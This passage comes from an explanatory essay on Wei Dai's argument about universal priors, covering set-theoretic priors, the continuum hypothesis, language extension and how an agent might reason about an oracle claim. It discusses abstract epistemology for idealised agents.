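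A set-theoretic prior would also be hard to use. Another commenter asked which bit gets the weight of the description "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1". The continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms. Dai answered that the weight goes to 0 if the hypothesis is true and to 1 if it is false, but he had no method for reasoning with such a prior.

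An agent could extend its language whenever it met something it couldn't describe. But if someone could write down the rule for extending the language, Dai's argument would apply to the prior that the rule produces. An agent could also give programs 99% of its belief and keep 1% for everything else. This avoids giving everything else a probability of zero, but "everything else" makes no predictions, so no evidence could count for or against it.

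People can consider the aliens' claim without such a prior. They understand the statement "this box is an oracle", work out some of its consequences and check them. A program can do this too, for example by deriving that if the box answers that p never halts, it must give the same answer for a program that runs p twice. The agent in Dai's story gives the claim zero probability because it treats every hypothesis as a program that generates the data, but a reasoner can be a program without doing that. In the 2009 discussion, Dai suggested that an agent could use probabilities it can't calculate, such as one divided by the hundredth busy beaver number, and choose between bets by proving which is better. When it couldn't prove which was better, it would need a theory of mathematical uncertainty, which Dai did not have.
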